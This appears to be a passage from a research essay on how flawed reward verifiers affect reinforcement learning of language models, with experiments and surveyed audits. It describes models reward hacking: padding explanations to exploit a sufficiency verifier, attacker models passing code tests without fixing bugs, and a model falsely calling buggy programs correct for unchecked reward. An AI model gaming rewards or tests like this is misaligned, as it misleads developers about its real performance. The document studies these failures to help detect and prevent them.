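The sufficiency verifier led to padding. In the first run, true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the verifier scored the same answers at 0.940. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got shorter in both, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier also led to padding, which suggests the cause was the lack of a penalty for irrelevant features.

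Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the outcome-only verifier saturated and 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. True reward ended at 0.714, close to where it began, while the verifier gave the model a perfect score.

Random noise weakened the signal without saturating it, and true reward ended lower as the noise increased. The 15% error rate applied to each of ten features, so about 80% of explanations had at least one error in their list of citations. This makes it different from the similar-sounding rate that Plesner and colleagues found nearly harmless. The result also depended on the training method. With 15% noise and no limit on the size of each update, an earlier run fell to 0.083, although the researchers measured that on only eight situations.

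The last three verifiers mostly preserved the ranking of explanations and did little or no harm. With the missing-rule verifier, the model ended its first run with a reward of only 0.619 and its second with 0.458, yet its true reward was about as high as in the control runs. A developer who judged the runs by their rewards would have kept the padded model and discarded this one.

### How much the audit predicted

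The researchers define a run's damage as the average final true reward of the two control runs, 0.871, minus the run's own final true reward. The first sufficiency run's damage is 0.204. Only 0.064 of this is a fall in true reward, and the other 0.140 is improvement the model would have made with an exact verifier.

They fitted a simple formula to the results:

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps with a learning signal. They estimated β as 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, very close to the actual damage. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

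The difference between the two values of β depends on including u. Fitting the same results with selection error alone reverses their order, giving 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. The outcome-only run causes the reversal because it combines the highest selection error with moderate damage. The claim that optimism is more harmful therefore depends on the pilot run as well as the audit.

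The fit was also retrospective, because the researchers audited the verifiers on the training gates only after the first set of runs. They had predicted the padding beforehand, but kept no timestamped record of the prediction. Their informal prediction that the model would exploit the language-model judge was wrong. They based it on the judge's score of 0.884 for the untrained model's explanations, when the explanations' true reward was 0.731. On the audit's explanations, the same judge scored slightly below the true reward, and training against it did no harm.

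The judge's sign therefore depended on which explanations the researchers used. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that measured ranking accuracy can be misleading if the policy's own answers differ substantially from the test answers. When there are no ties, ranking accuracy is one minus the selection error.

For a stronger test, the researchers rewrote the training program, added a second model and registered their predictions before the new runs. The sufficiency verifier again caused padding. Its measured damage was above zero in all ten new runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. It also did more harm than the missing-rule verifier in every comparison, and optimistic verifiers again had the larger β.

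The amount of damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new sufficiency runs, but averaged 0.218 in the original ones. The table compares the formula's predictions with the first set of new runs.

| Verifier | Predicted damage | Observed damage |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| Sufficiency | 0.311 | 0.084 |
| Coarse groups | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Missing rule | 0.051 | −0.004 |

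The standard errors are about 0.03, so the order of the smaller results is uncertain. But the formula clearly failed to predict how little harm the outcome-only verifier would do. The evidence that the ordering replicated is strongest for the contrast between the sufficiency verifier and the verifiers that preserve rankings.

The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, but none accounted for it. They found that the model's starting ability mattered. When they gave the second model more preparation before reinforcement learning, the damage from the sufficiency verifier rose from 0.017 to 0.087. The verifier was the same in both runs, so auditing it alone could not have predicted the increase.

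Another test used real sets of access rules, nine for training and five for testing. The audit gave similar results for the sufficiency and outcome-only verifiers. But the rules were easy to explain, even the exact verifier gave no learning signal on 85 of the 150 steps, and none of the flawed verifiers did measurable damage. The evidence for the audit therefore comes from one family of artificial gates and from models with about 4 billion parameters.

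All these runs on artificial gates used the same task. Whichever verifier the developer used, people would disagree about the explanations to the same extent, and a proper check would cost the same and take equally long. A forecast based only on those three measures would have been identical for every run, yet final true reward in the original runs ranged from 0.639 to 0.905. The choice of verifier therefore matters a great deal within a task. The runs don't show that an audit is better at comparing tasks, because the researchers didn't compare tasks that differed in disagreement, cost or delay.

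### Matching the outcomes to the Goodhart effects

Padding could count as three of the four effects. It looks extremal because the number of citations rose above its usual range. It also looks adversarial because the policy exploited a flaw in the verifier, though ordinary trial and error could have produced the same behavior.

Causal Goodhart fits best. Ordinary explanations that settle the decision tend to cite the right features. Suppose an explanation cites only two of the three features that matter, for a true reward of 0.8. If the model adds the third feature and five irrelevant ones, the sufficiency score rises to its maximum, but the true reward falls to 0.55. Once the cited features settle the decision, adding an irrelevant one never lowers the sufficiency score, even if the explanation cites only a few features. Optimization can therefore expose the flaw among ordinary explanations,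 without reaching unfamiliar ones.

Saturation doesn't match any of the effects. Manheim and Garrabrant describe optimization that destroys a relationship between proxy and goal, but the outcome-only verifier's ranking was close to chance before training began. Once nearly every answer had a perfect score, there was also little left to optimize, and the main loss was missed improvement.

Dilution resembles regressional Goodhart, but not exactly. Under independent noise, true reward should rise less but not fall below its starting level. With 15% and 30% noise, it ended below 0.731, perhaps because the errors weren't independent of quality. A flip can raise the score of a poor explanation but can only lower the score of one that cites exactly the right features. Noisy updates may also have damaged the policy in ways unrelated to selection.

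The flawed verifiers also loosely resemble the three difficulties. Random noise is similar to disagreement, and the outcome-only, sufficiency and recall-only verifiers are like the partial checks a developer might use to save money. A verifier with a missing rule is similar to one that is updated late. On this reading, noise led to something like the predicted regressional loss, two of the partial checks led to exploitation, and the third led to saturation. The out-of-date verifier did no harm, but it was missing only one rule, and deleting a rule changed 2% to 10% of the gate's decisions in the researchers' first audit. A verifier that was further out of date might have done worse.

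### Audits of real verifiers

Most verifiers don't come with an exact true reward, but developers can still look for wrong answers that a verifier accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. The researcher generated answers with known flaws and gave them to two verifiers, one with deliberate bugs and one with stricter rules. The buggy mathematics verifier accepted 83% of the wrong answers because it took the first number it found as the answer. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero.

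Fuzzing an existing mathematics checker, *math-verify*, showed that the measured error rate depends on how a wrong answer is defined. The checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that the study counted as wrong, but all 10 contained the right number, just not in the format that the stricter rules required. A low error rate can also be misleading. A checker for structured data accepted none of 80 wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of them.

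*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined the tests for 49 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A language model acting as the attacker tried to write code changes that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, and it succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks. A stronger attacker succeeded on an average of 57.8% over three runs against the same tests.

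An audit with a weak attacker can therefore make a verifier look safe. Audits can also report false alarms. The first version of Rajan's study gave a rate of 28.6%, but on three tasks the supposed exploit was the correct fix. The corrected rates still count any difference in behavior from the reference fix. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report gives rates of 8.2% and 21.8%.

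Tests can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from the SWE-Gym collection and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of them could reject a correct fix. Two families of language models did the audit, and they agreed on 963 of these tasks. If a verifier rejects as many right answers as it accepts wrong ones, the signed gap can be zero even though the policy may be able to exploit the wrong acceptances.

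Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, found that a visual reward model's overall score hid poor performance on the cases that optimization made more common. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations of a reward model predict the trained policy's performance better than averages do.

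### From finding errors to predicting damage

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied what happens when a policy trains on faulty tests, which Rajan's audit doesn't show. The study used three small models and short Python problems. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from each model. A problem's "leakiness" was the share of programs that failed a much larger set of extra tests, out of those that passed the original tests.

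Leakiness predicted where false rewards would occur during training, with rank correlations of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.70 for the three models. For the first model, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on leaky problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. But after 400 steps, that model's solve rate on new problems was only 0.20 percentage points lower than that of a copy trained on the extra tests. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on this gap was 0.75 points.

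The programs counted as wrong were mostly of kinds that the untrained models already wrote, and they didn't become more common over training. Zhang examined all 2,821 falsely rewarded programs from the first model and found that only about 48% contained real errors. Most of the rest failed because of problems in the extra tests. The audit predicted which problems would reward bad programs, but this did little damage, at least in small models over a short run.

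Predicting damage requires information about the policy. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives a forecast that includes this information. In one task, a model decides whether a program is correct. It earns b for answering "correct", which the checker can't confirm, and r for answering "buggy" with an input that exposes the bug. If a fraction p of its attempts to expose bugs succeed, an attempt earns pr on average. Claiming that a buggy program is correct always earns b, so the forecast compares pr/b with 1.

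The experiments covered seven settings across logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. The model ended up almost always giving the unchecked answer in most runs with pr/b below 1 and in none with pr/b above 1. Some runs just below 1 recovered because the model's attempts improved in time.

A model's ability could change the result under the same reward. On harder logic puzzles, a model with p = 0.66 had pr/b = 0.92, and none of its three runs stayed mostly honest. Extra training raised p to 0.77, which increased the ratio to about 1.07 with r and b unchanged, and all three runs stayed mostly honest. Raising r doesn't fully solve the problem, because at a ratio of 3 the code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

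An audit before training can also miss errors that only appear once a policy starts searching for reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training environments that were audited in advance but still needed 305 fixes across 114 of their code repositories during the run. In some environments, the answer was available in the project's history or on another branch of the code.

Repairing tests doesn't guarantee that they are safe either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that engineers repaired or removed 480 of a benchmark's 731 tasks after an audit. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits for 23.

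### What the three measures offer without a verifier

All these audits need a verifier to test, but the three measures can be estimated without one. A developer deciding whether to train a model on diabetes advice may not have a verifier yet. Two specialists could review a few dozen plans and roughly estimate disagreement and checking cost within days, and the delay in outcomes is already known from medical research. These estimates could help the developer decide what kind of verifier to build, or whether to attempt the task at all.

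The audits also need reference judgments that are close to the truth. Moya and colleagues proved that training records alone aren't enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong, so those judgments have to come from elsewhere. For diabetes plans, they might come from a panel of specialists, who also make mistakes. Suppose the panel picks the wrong plan in 10% of pairs, independently of the verifier. A verifier with a true selection error of 5% would then appear to have a selection error of 14%. If the verifier learned from the same specialists and shares their mistakes, its selection error would look too low instead.

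The difficulty of the task also limits the audit. Estimating a selection error of about 20% to within five percentage points takes around 250 comparisons. Experts needed roughly an hour per comparison in *GDPval*, and at that rate the audit would take 250 hours of specialists' time for one verifier. If the standard is the patient's health after fifteen years, the audit takes at least fifteen years. The three measures therefore help predict how well a developer can test a verifier, even if they can't predict how it will fail.

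Some tests don't require knowing the true quality of every plan. A specialist can make a clearly worse version of a sound plan, for example by adding an invented trial or a dangerous dose. A verifier that prefers the altered version has made an error, whatever the original plan's exact quality. The gate study used the same idea when it padded explanations with irrelevant features. This method takes relatively little work and needs no long-term outcomes, but it finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.
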